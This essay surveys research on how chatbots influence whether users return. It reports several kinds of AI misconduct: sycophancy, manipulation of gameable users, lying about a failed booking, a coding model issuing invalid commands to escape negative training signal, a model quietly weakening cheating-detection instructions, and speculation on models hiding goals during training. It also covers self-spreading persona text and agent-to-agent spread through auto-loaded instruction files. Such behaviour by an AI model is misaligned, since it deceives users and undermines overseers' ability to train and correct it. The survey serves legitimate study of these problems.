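To know whether seeds spread by themselves, researchers would need to measure how many people see a seed, how many of them try it, how often it works, and how many of the people it works for post a seed themselves. Suppose a post containing a seed reaches 1,000 people and 1% of them try it. If it works for half of those ten people, and one in ten of the people it works for posts a seed, each post leads to half a new post on average. Seeds would then die out unless people kept inventing new ones. Lopez's tests give a rough figure for how often seeds work, but nobody knows the other rates.

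People may also spread the text for reasons of their own. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* argued that anyone who believed a conscious being needed help would naturally post messages for it. The commenter compared leaving out that belief to describing Christianity as an infectious text without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez agreed that altruism and curiosity play a large part, but thought the chatbots had also encouraged people to feel important. Other commenters replied that many of these users probably felt important already.

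Some of the personas may be role-play in which the chatbot follows the user's lead. One user quoted by CivAI thought for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious. When the user challenged it, ChatGPT replied, "We thought that's what you wanted." That reply doesn't confirm that the persona was role-play, because ChatGPT may still have been following the user's lead.

Users can also write seeds themselves. One commenter made one by imitating the examples in the post, and it seemed to work on Claude. Another suggested that a seed might carry very little information and just trigger something the model already tends to do. Lopez's later tests support this, since GPT-4o produced the same themes without a seed and with little encouragement. If so, two strangers could post nearly identical manifestos without copying each other.

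In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas accepts the comparison with parasites but applies it to the text, not the persona. Douglas argues that a persona could be friendly and sincere while the text that produces it spreads in harmful ways. If selection is strong, distinct versions should develop for different routes of spread, such as Reddit posts and private relationships. If the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026, that would be evidence against strong selection and could count against the comparison. Nobody seems to have published a count that would settle the question.

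### Later studies

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined full conversations, which Lopez mostly lacked. It covered 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who said that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, so users didn't need to find a seed online to encounter such claims. But many of the participants came from a support group, and others had appeared in news stories, so the figure doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The study also didn't test whether text spread from one person to another.

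In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) directly studied how text spreads, but only between AI agents, with no people involved. They used a language model to write and refine text that would spread. When each agent reworded the message, it often changed until little of the original idea was left. Text that included a request for exact copying changed much less. It also spread better when agents saved it in a file that loaded automatically at the start of each session, such as a coding assistant's instruction file.

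The texts in these experiments often had the same themes as the Reddit personas, including consciousness, persistence and resonance. Most of these themes were about as common in the language model's first drafts as in the versions that spread best, so they seem to come largely from how models write about self-spreading ideas. This is another reason not to treat similar posts on Reddit as proof of copying.

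In these experiments, adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected the agent almost completely, and some warned agents persuaded others to delete the text. Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked at Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such text but no evidence that any had been very successful.

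## What happens when a chatbot is trained or selected for return visits?

Most of the experiments on flattery and persuasion asked people whether they would use a chatbot again. Companies have records of who came back, and some have used those records to decide which replies a chatbot sends or which version to release.

A company can train a model for return visits, changing it so that it more often writes the kind of reply that scored well. It can also select for return visits by choosing among models' replies, or among whole models, without changing the models themselves. Chai, a companion app, tested selecting single replies in 2023. Both training and selection contributed to the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025.

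### Picking the best of four replies

On Chai, people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how Chai Research, the company behind Chai, tried to get more users to return.

The chatbot was GPT-J, a small open model that the researchers had trained further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland. They then added a reward model to judge its replies, without changing the chatbot again.

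1. The researchers took replies from a collection of 50 million partial conversations on the app and labelled each one good or bad according to what the user did next.
2. They trained the reward model to predict that label from the reply and the conversation before it.
3. In live chats, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies to each message.
4. The reward model scored all four, and the user saw only the one with the highest score.

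The researchers compared three ways of labelling a reply. With the continuation signal, a reply counted as good if the user kept chatting after it. With the no-retry signal, it counted as good if the user didn't press the button that asks for a different reply. The combined signal required both.

These signals can favour different replies. Suppose a user writes that she is going to bed. One candidate reply wishes her good night, and another asks what she hopes to dream about. Training on the continuation signal would probably favour the question, since few people keep chatting after "good night". Training on the no-retry signal would favour it less, because few people would ask the chatbot to replace "good night".

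### Longer conversations and more returns

Irvine and colleagues tested each of the three reward models on a separate group of new users for thirty days. A fourth group used a chatbot with no reward model, and the table shows changes relative to that group.

| Signal | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| No retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
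| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users normally still used the app on day 30, a rise of 30.3% would bring that to about 13%. The margins of error are around 4.5 points, so the combined signal may be no better than the no-retry signal alone. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with a few results still given as "X%". But the gains are large compared with the margins, and they grew over the month, so they weren't just a burst of early interest.

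Of the three reward models, the one using the continuation signal lengthened conversations the most but brought back the fewest people. A team that looked only at conversation length would have chosen the worst model for retention.

Retries fell by about the same amount in all three groups, and slightly more with the continuation signal than with the no-retry signal, so the results don't show that people return because they get fewer bad replies. The continuation signal may have favoured replies that were hard to leave unanswered but not especially enjoyable. This is a guess, because the results are counts of messages and users and don't include a comparison of how the chosen replies were worded.

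The test is still some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot's outputs affect whether people come back. All four groups used the same app and the same underlying chatbot, and the researchers counted returns over a month. The method also improved with more training data. In shorter tests, each tenfold increase in the reward model's data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, and large companies have far more data than Chai had.

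Chai Research has kept using retention as a measure of success. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) picked one of three small models at random to write each reply, and report that this retained more users than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. They concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", but the measure they added, the average time that visiting users spent on the app, is no better at showing whether people benefit.

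A timeline in Chai Research's *Strategic Round II* credits the 2023 reward model with a "huge boost" in day-30 retention. A 2025 press release carried by the American television station WFMJ says newer training methods also lengthened retention. Chai Research's *Applied Research* lists only two papers, the later from January 2024, and the company doesn't seem to have published another test comparing signals like its 2023 one.

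Selecting a chatbot for retention doesn't necessarily make it the most manipulative. When De Freitas and colleagues tested how chatbots on six apps responded to users saying goodbye, Chai's characters used manipulative tactics less often than those on four of the other five apps.

### How OpenAI chose version HH

In early 2023, OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure inside the company.

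That month OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o. The investigation and OpenAI's own accounts give this sequence:

1. Engineers made many versions of the model, each with a slightly different training recipe.
2. They narrowed these down to a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety.
3. They tried the finalists on some users in A/B tests. One version, later called HH inside the company, stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.
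4. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and thought it felt off. A member of the team said so to the reporters. HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.
5. OpenAI released HH anyway. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day.
6. Users complained at once. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

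The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges that it was wrong to favour good results from users over its testers' doubts.

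Some of the flattery remained after the withdrawal. OpenAI went back to a late-March version known as GG, which chief executive Sam Altman also counted among the updates that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to the investigation, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why HH flattered people, and why OpenAI released it

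HH learned to flatter people during training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals for qualities such as correctness and safety, and the weight on each signal affects which answers the model learns to give. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

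A small change in how much user ratings count can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The honest answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3, if user ratings count for 10% of the total, but the flattering answer does, 7.5 to 6.5, if they count for half. With these invented scores, the result changes once user ratings count for more than a third.

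Selection explains why HH reached the public. OpenAI could have released another candidate or kept the existing model, but it chose HH because of what users did and said in the A/B tests.

Return visits seem to have mattered only at this stage. OpenAI's accounts describe training on ratings of individual answers and don't mention training on whether people came back. OpenAI says its A/B tests compare "usage patterns", among other things, but the claim that HH drew more daily return visits comes from the four employees.

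Correcting only the training or only the selection would leave the other cause in place. If OpenAI lowered the weight on thumbs-up ratings but kept choosing versions by their A/B results, it could still choose a model that had become flattering for some other reason. If the Model Behavior team had been able to block HH, the public wouldn't have received it, but the same training recipe would probably have produced more models like it. OpenAI promised to address both causes by giving long-term satisfaction more weight in its use of feedback, and by blocking launches over a model's behaviour even when the A/B tests looked good.

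The episode is weaker evidence that flattery itself brings people back. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, which may explain HH's additional daily visits. OpenAI withdrew it within days, before anyone could learn whether the extra visits would last. The episode does show that a version can do well on user preference and return visits while having a fault that staff noticed in conversation and the company's other tests missed. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process at the time, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

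### What OpenAI says it measures

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares more about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for" and does not judge success by time spent or clicks. It added that less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. The same day, it introduced reminders to take a break.

OpenAI also said that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". A spokeswoman gave the Times much the same explanation.

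Two months later, Turley told staff that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

This goal doesn't contradict the August statement, which never said that OpenAI ignored return visits. OpenAI could also meet the goal partly by attracting new users. But using return visits to check whether a product is useful is different from trying to increase them. A team with a target for return visits can reach it by improving the answers or by doing anything else that gets weekly users to open the app every day.

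### When does a return visit show usefulness?

OpenAI's defence works best when people can quickly tell whether an answer was good and can easily go elsewhere if it wasn't. A programmer who asks ChatGPT to fix an error can run the code within a minute. If its fixes fail often enough, she will try Claude or Gemini. If she comes back to ChatGPT the next week with a different error, that is good evidence that the earlier answers helped.

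Entertainment is another favourable case, since people can judge whether they enjoyed a conversation. Consistent with this, replies chosen using Chai's no-retry signal, which aims to avoid rejection, brought people back more than replies chosen to prolong the chat. However, people can enjoy something every evening and still wish they did it less.

The defence is weaker for advice that takes weeks to prove right or wrong. Someone who asks on Monday whether to confront her boss, and returns on Tuesday to plan what to say, doesn't yet know whether the advice was good. A measure of daily returns therefore counts many people before they can judge the advice.

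*RLHS* (2025) provides some evidence that this delay matters. It tests a training method in which feedback on an answer comes after a simulation of the answer's consequences. In a study with human participants, satisfaction with a model trained on immediate feedback dropped once people saw the outcomes (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹). Participants were rating the model, not deciding whether to use it again, but someone who returns the next day may, like someone giving immediate feedback, not yet know how the answer turned out.

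A return visit can also mean that the last answer failed, as when someone has to ask about the same headache again. OpenAI recognises that a short visit can be a sign of success. It can also be a good sign when someone doesn't come back because the problem has gone.

Averages can hide harm to a small group. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. They describe people who came back every day, for many hours a day. The cases show that frequent return can accompany serious harm, but not how common such crises are or how many ChatGPT caused. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all of them went from using ChatGPT every other day to every day, the average share of users active on a given day would rise by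 less than 0.04 percentage points, which the company would barely notice and would count as a small improvement.

### A signal that predicts return can mislead in training

Return visits are hard to train on directly because they come late and depend on many other things, so a company may instead train on something that predicts them. Meta tried this with the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from its assistant, Meta AI.

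In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) first checked which reactions were associated with retention. They counted new users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day. A ten-percentage-point rise in the share of first-day messages that got a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. This gives OpenAI's defence some support, because people who disliked the answers were less likely to return.

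The researchers then trained a reward model to predict hearts and used it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, to train versions of the assistant. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than a version trained with no weight on them. Its helpfulness score, from a reward model based on trained raters' judgments, fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

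Some of the extra hearts came from saying "bye" more often. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version trained with the most weight on hearts said "bye" about four times as often as the version trained with none. In one example, a version trained on hearts replied to a greeting by saying that it had been nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?"

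Training on a signal that correlated with return visits produced a chatbot that tried to end conversations. Han and colleagues reported an increase in hearts but not in returning users, and noted that this way of getting hearts might damage long-term engagement. Hearts correlated with retention when people gave them freely to an ordinary assistant, but a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

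### Engagement targets in 2026

Few AI companies publish figures on how often people return, but some figures become public in other ways. IANS's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (November 2026) reported on an investigation into the companion app Talkie. Documents from its developer, the Chinese company MiniMax, reportedly showed that people spent an average of more than 70 minutes a day on Talkie and its Chinese counterpart.

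Meta has disclosed much more about how it tries to raise such figures. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to improve engagement, which the paper divides into breadth and depth.

In a week-long test, the researchers recorded whether each person used the characters in each period, such as a day. Breadth is the average share of periods in which people used the characters, so it is close to a measure of return visits. If one person was active on two of the seven days and another on four, breadth for the two is the average of 2/7 and 4/7, or 3/7. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used the characters at all.

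Meta tested eight versions on the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of them raised both measures, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%. Version 12 left breadth almost unchanged and lowered depth by 2.9%. It had been trained too hard to score well on the reward model, which scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, but only 43.7% of the time on prompts from internal testers. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The researchers now try to keep a new version's win rate on the reward model below 65%.

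Most of the reward came from trained raters who compared replies by how engaging they were. Meta also built models to predict what users would do, including whether they would write again within ten minutes, a measure much like Chai's continuation signal. It decided not to train directly on these predictions, partly because the researchers feared repeating ChatGPT's sycophancy problem. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common. Meta still used the predictions that a user would continue or give a thumbs-up to help choose example replies for training.

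Some of the extra visits may have come from a better product. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Needless refusals also fell, from over 20% to under 5% across the whole project. Other changes are harder to judge, such as a rise in replies with positive sentiment from about 45% to 60%, or a feature that let characters send unrequested pictures, which helped raise breadth by 2.1%. Meta's tests covered safety, general ability and many features of the replies, but didn't measure whether the people who came back more often were better off.

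## Does training on single conversations give a model reasons to affect later ones?

Most chatbot training scores one reply or one conversation at a time, which suggests that it can't favour a reply for bringing the user back later. If a model's reward depends only on Monday's conversation, a return visit on Tuesday doesn't affect that reward. A reply might still bring the user back, but only as a side effect.

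The argument holds for some training methods but not for others that look just as short-sighted. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested it on learning programs far simpler than a chatbot, for which they could work out exactly what each method rewards.

### Incentives that training can hide

Distributional shift is a change in the inputs a system receives. If a program learned to predict car crashes from summer data, the first snow causes a shift. Krueger and colleagues call a shift auto-induced when the system's own outputs cause it. This can be good, as when a collision alarm gets drivers to brake, which prevents crashes and so changes the alarm's future inputs. A chatbot causes an auto-induced shift whenever its answers affect who uses it next or what they ask.

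Krueger and colleagues use four terms to describe incentives when a system may be able to raise its score by changing its inputs. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the score. It is hidden if the training method wouldn't teach the behaviour at better than chance rates, however long the training lasted and however capable the learner was, and revealed if it would. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. If training is too short, it may not pursue even a revealed incentive.

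Suppose a chatbot's score is the share of its answers that users like. It has 100 users who use it equally, half of whom like 90% of its answers and half only 60%, so the average is 75%. If the chatbot drives away 25 of the harder-to-please users, the average rises to 80% although no answer has improved. The score therefore creates an incentive to drive those users away. Training that only compares replies to the same message would hide this incentive, because no reply gets credit for who uses the chatbot the next day. Some users may still leave, but training won't push the chatbot toward making them leave.

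### A game against one's past self

Krueger and colleagues tested which methods keep such an incentive hidden, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move. At each step, the learner cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
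|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the learner half a point more now, whatever it did last time. But a learner that always defects gets −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Despite its name, cooperation is the behaviour the researchers wanted to avoid, because it gives up reward now to improve a later situation. A chatbot would do something similar if holding back a useful fact got it a slightly worse rating today but left it with an easily pleased user tomorrow.

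The researchers trained the learners only on the reward for the current step, so a learner passed the test if it consistently defected. Ordinary learners, which were trained with a method called REINFORCE, almost always passed. REINFORCE makes an action more likely when it earns a high reward. The benefit of cooperating arrives one step too late to be included in that reward, so the reassuring argument is correct for this method.

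### Copying the better performers

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The reward and each learner's own training process stayed the same. With large populations and frequent copying, the learners often cooperated.

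The arithmetic explains why. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p at every step. On average, its previous move adds p to its reward and its current move costs p/2, and the game always subtracts 1/2:

average reward = p − p/2 − 1/2 = (p − 1)/2

This rises from −1/2 when the learner never cooperates to 0 when it always does. The training inside each learner responds only to the p/2 lost by cooperating, so it pushes p down. Copying is based on total rewards, which tend to be higher for learners with a higher p, so it pushes p up.

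Cooperation appeared even when copying took place after every step, which left no time for cooperating to raise a learner's later reward before the comparison. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it tends to have a higher reward. They also replaced the copying with an outer method that adjusted learners to increase their total reward over several steps. This also produced cooperation, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

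In another test, a learner had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero, so its best guess for both was zero. But if it guessed above 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary learners kept guessing close to zero, while population-based training often led to the less accurate guess above 0.5. This is a small-scale example of an old worry that an oracle built for accuracy might influence which questions it gets.

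### Why a short-sighted method sometimes failed

Q-learning failed the game without any copying. Krueger and colleagues used a version that keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action, ignores future reward, and usually picks the action with the higher average.

If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating would average −1/2, so the learner would defect. But its moves come in runs. Most cooperative moves follow other cooperative moves and earn 0, while most defections follow other defections and earn −1/2. The two averages can therefore end up almost equal, and the learner never settles on defecting.

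In 10 of 30 runs, the learner kept cooperating most of the time. The researchers had given each learner one artificial memory of a defection that earned −1/2, and had begun the game as if the learner had just cooperated. Without an unusual start of this kind, the learner always ended up defecting. The result is a reason to check in detail how a training method works, but it isn't evidence that short-sighted methods usually fail.

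In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, Joe Carlsmith argues that what matters is the period over which training actually penalises a model for ignoring consequences, which may differ from the unit developers find natural to call an episode, such as one chat. For example, language models learn to predict text one small piece at a time, but the usual design also rewards computation that helps to predict later pieces. Treating each prediction as a separate episode would therefore wrongly suggest that training never favours preparing for the rest of the text.

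### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a simple news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A recommender had to predict which article each visitor would click, and its choices affected who came back. Users of a given type visited more often if the article at the top of the page interested them. Seeing an article also increased their interest in its topic.

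The researchers ran 20 recommenders with and without copying the most accurate ones. With copying, accuracy rose faster, but the audience and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically had only one type of user.

The recommenders were selected only for accuracy, not for return visits, but a recommender can become more accurate when predictable users come back and others don't. The researchers built these changes into the simulation, so it can't show how strong they are on real sites. It does show that copying can speed up the changes and make the changes in interests larger. Among recommenders with the same accuracy, copying was associated with more change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that stronger systems are more likely to exploit such an incentive.

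The researchers tried to remove the incentive with context swapping, which repeatedly moves each learner to a different copy of the environment. A learner that cooperates then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating no longer helps it win the comparison. In the game, this usually reduced cooperation to near the level seen in ordinary training, although groups of ten learners with copying at every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

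Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes on the news site. Copies of the news site grew different from one another, whereas every copy of the game had the same rules and the same best move. If one audience came to consist of sports fans and another of politics readers, a recommender that had learned to serve the first would do badly with the second. When the researchers used swapping without copying, it mainly made learning harder.

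A chatbot company could try something similar in its A/B tests. Normally each user stays with one version for the whole test, so if a version brings someone back, the return visit counts in that version's results. If the company instead assigned each user a random version every day, the return visit would often count toward a different version. But the company would also lose much of its evidence about which version people found useful over time.

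### What a chatbot's reward covers

Meta's training of its AI characters is close to the short-sighted case. Nie and colleagues used fixed beginnings of conversations and trained the model only on the final reply. Later conversations could not change the reward for that reply.

A reward for a single reply can still include a prediction about the future. Carlsmith gives the example of a company that immediately rewards a model for actions that seem likely to raise long-term profit. Similarly, Chai's reward model for continued chatting favoured replies for their expected effect on the next call. Developers can also use such predictions for safety. *MONA* (2025), for example, combines a short-term reward with an overseer's judgment of how useful an action will be later.

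It is less clear how far ahead such predictions are useful. Han and colleagues, who trained Meta's assistant to earn heart reactions, list whether a user returns the next day among the signals a company could use. Their model predicted hearts well, and its average scores for ten versions of the assistant had a correlation of 0.95 with the rates of hearts in live tests. But they warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model, and leave training on retention to future work.

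Some companies wait for users' actual reactions and train their models on them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor does this with its model Composer. Users usually react within an hour, and the company can release a retrained model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, this training reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

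Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to code, and there was no penalty for code it hadn't written. So Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. As an unintended result, users had to send another message to answer each question, although nothing in the reward favoured extra messages. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming rarer and changed the reward.

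Composer also learned to affect its own training data. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Training then led Composer to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from counting against it. Cursor fixed this by including the invalid commands as negative examples.

### Rewards that span several sessions

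Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, whether or not they belong to the same transcript. If a company gave a model one reward for a whole month of conversations with someone, the month would be a single episode. A reply on the first day could then earn reward by bringing the person back on the twentieth, so the argument that training gives the model no reason to affect later conversations wouldn't apply.

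Researchers are developing the methods that such training would need:

- *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) gives an agent several attempts at a task and credits early attempts for later success. An agent can therefore benefit from exploring first, even if its first attempt fails.
- *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) gives agents a memory of a user's preferences and derives rewards from how the user behaves. The purpose is to spare people from repeating themselves in every session.
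- *MemBuilder* (2026) trains a model to write memories of dialogues that span dozens of sessions. The reward depends mainly on how accurately the memories allow it to answer questions.

None of these methods rewards a model for getting the user to return. But the same way of assigning credit could work with return visits as the reward, and a company that already records visits would have the data for it.

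Recommendation systems are closer to this. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes three- to four-week live tests at Pinterest of a system that rewards recommendations for what users do later. Rewarding deeper sessions increased the number of successful sessions, in which users did something such as save or search, and the time people spent, each by less than 0.5%. Pinterest had found that successful sessions correlated with how many days people used the site. No chatbot company seems to have published a comparable test of training on later sessions.

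### Is choosing a chatbot like copying the best learner?

Choosing among finished models is an outer loop around training, like the copying in Krueger's experiments. Meta's week-long tests of its characters could favour effects on later visits that training on single replies did not account for. Meta also used these tests to choose how to train. Nie and colleagues switched from one reinforcement learning method to another because the second produced more engagement. OpenAI's choice of version HH likewise added a round of selection on top of training.

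Chatbots also influence whose conversations they are later trained on. Meta took many of its training prompts from recent conversations with users, so people who had stopped using the characters no longer contributed any. Each new version therefore learned mainly from people who had kept using earlier ones.

In one respect, the case for concern is simpler for chatbots than for Krueger's learners. In the game, population-based training led to cooperation that the researchers never asked for. Meta's stated goal was greater use, so greater use didn't have to emerge from its outer loop as an unintended way of raising some other score.

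But a company's outer loop is much weaker. Krueger and colleagues needed large populations and frequent copying, and their largest experiments had 1,000 learners. If Meta learned only whether to keep a version from each of its eight public tests, it got eight yes-or-no answers in about nine months. The reward model can score far more replies than that in a single round of training. Carlsmith also expects outer loops to exert much less pressure than the training inside them, at least in some cases.

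Habits also pass from one version to the next differently. Population-based training copies a successful learner exactly, while Meta started each version from the same base model, Llama 3.1, and added new examples, including high-scoring replies that its models had written. A habit that brought people back could survive Meta's process, but only if it appeared in the chosen examples or earned a high reward again.

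The analogy therefore suggests that choosing chatbot versions by how often users return can preserve habits that training on single replies happens to produce, but probably can't build a complicated strategy from nothing. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests this. Researchers could train two lines of chatbots with the same reward for each reply, choose versions by retention in one line and at random in the other, and compare their replies after several rounds.

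### Targeting people whose ratings are easy to win

A model can learn to influence people in harmful ways even if its reward covers only one conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Conversations lasted one or two turns. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

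In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as using drugs or stealing. Some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. The researchers call these users gameable because a harmful reply can get a good rating from them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving most other users appropriate advice.

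A simplified example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose two out of 100 people like encouragement and the other 98 like honest advice. A chatbot that gives everyone honest advice gets 98 good ratings, and one that encourages everyone gets two. One that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it likes gets 100. In the experiments, the chatbot could tell users apart from descriptions of them. Gameable users were described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also appeared in a version that didn't say they were gullible.

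Paid raters provide fewer such cues, since a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A chatbot that collects ratings from its own users can use their messages and perhaps memories of earlier chats.

Williams and colleagues found this behaviour difficult to remove. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce it, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the models' results on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the problem was gone.

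Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. But when the chatbot had to book travel and the booking tool failed, filtering changed how it deceived people. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Filtering led it to hide the failure in a way that is harder to recognise, by talking people out of the trip with questions such as whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

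All of this influence took place within a conversation, but it could make people more or less likely to use the chatbot again. Someone who believes a false booking confirmation will eventually find that they have no ticket, which gives them a good reason to stop using the chatbot. Someone who already depends on a chatbot therapist may return more often if it approves of whatever they want to do. The experiments don't show which effect is larger, because the simulated users never decided whether to come back.

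Williams and colleagues briefly tried rewards covering up to ten steps, and harmful behaviour didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect rewards that cover more steps to become more dangerous as methods improve. They may be right, but their results don't show it.

The main reason for caution about the study is that its users were simulated. The researchers think it plausible that a minority of real people would give such ratings, but they call their setup for advice about risky actions unrealistic. The models were also small by 2026 standards, although Google's Gemma 2 models behaved similarly, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

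### Could a model acquire goals that outlast its training episodes?

Even if training never rewards effects on later conversations, it could produce a model that pursues them. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model might instead acquire the goal of collecting as many as possible over all time. Both goals could earn the same reward during training, so training wouldn't necessarily remove the longer-term one. He compares this to evolution, which never selected for effects a trillion years away but has produced some people who care about them.

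By the same reasoning, a model trained on single conversations could acquire an aim such as keeping its users, as long as the aim didn't lower its scores. Knowing whether training rewards such an aim isn't enough to tell how likely a model is to acquire it.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers whether a model that pursues reward for its own sake would care only about the current episode. The model might care about other episodes too, because people use a single name, such as Claude, for every conversation with it, and training may reinforce that shared identity. But training would discourage a model from helping later episodes when doing so reduces its reward in the current one. The post argues that current training seems to lack this pressure, because episodes rarely affect one another.

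For reward-seeking models in the near future, the post gives a 55% chance that they would care only about the current episode, and a 20% chance that they would care about later episodes without hiding it. The remaining 25% is the chance that they would care about later episodes and behave differently during training to protect this aim. These are tentative guesses, and they don't cover how likely a model is to seek reward in the first place.

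The post describes its evidence for the broader view as weak. Researchers deliberately built a model that cheated to get reward, then asked it to write instructions for detecting such cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the instructions without being obvious, even though nobody would use them to judge that conversation.

Redwood Research adds that a model might pursue deployment itself, giving up reward if that made it more likely to stay in use. If companies choose models by return visits, such a model would have a reason to keep its users. But companies couldn't detect this aim from return visits alone. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* proposes predicting which patterns of thinking will be selected from the actions they would lead to and how much those actions would help the patterns influence the deployed model. By that method, a chatbot that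 flatters people out of habit and one that flatters them so that they return would do equally well if they wrote the same replies.

A chatbot that flatters out of habit and one that flatters to keep users would act differently when flattery stopped working. If a user disliked praise, the first might keep praising them and lose them. The second would try something else, perhaps blunt criticism, and switch again if that failed. Researchers could test for the second kind by simulating users who respond to different tactics and checking whether a chatbot changes its approach whenever someone is about to leave, even if the new approach makes its answers worse.

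## When does influence over the user stop initiation from working as a check?

Every useful tool affects whether people use it again, so such influence doesn't by itself weaken user initiation as a check. Identifying the influence that does requires a further test.

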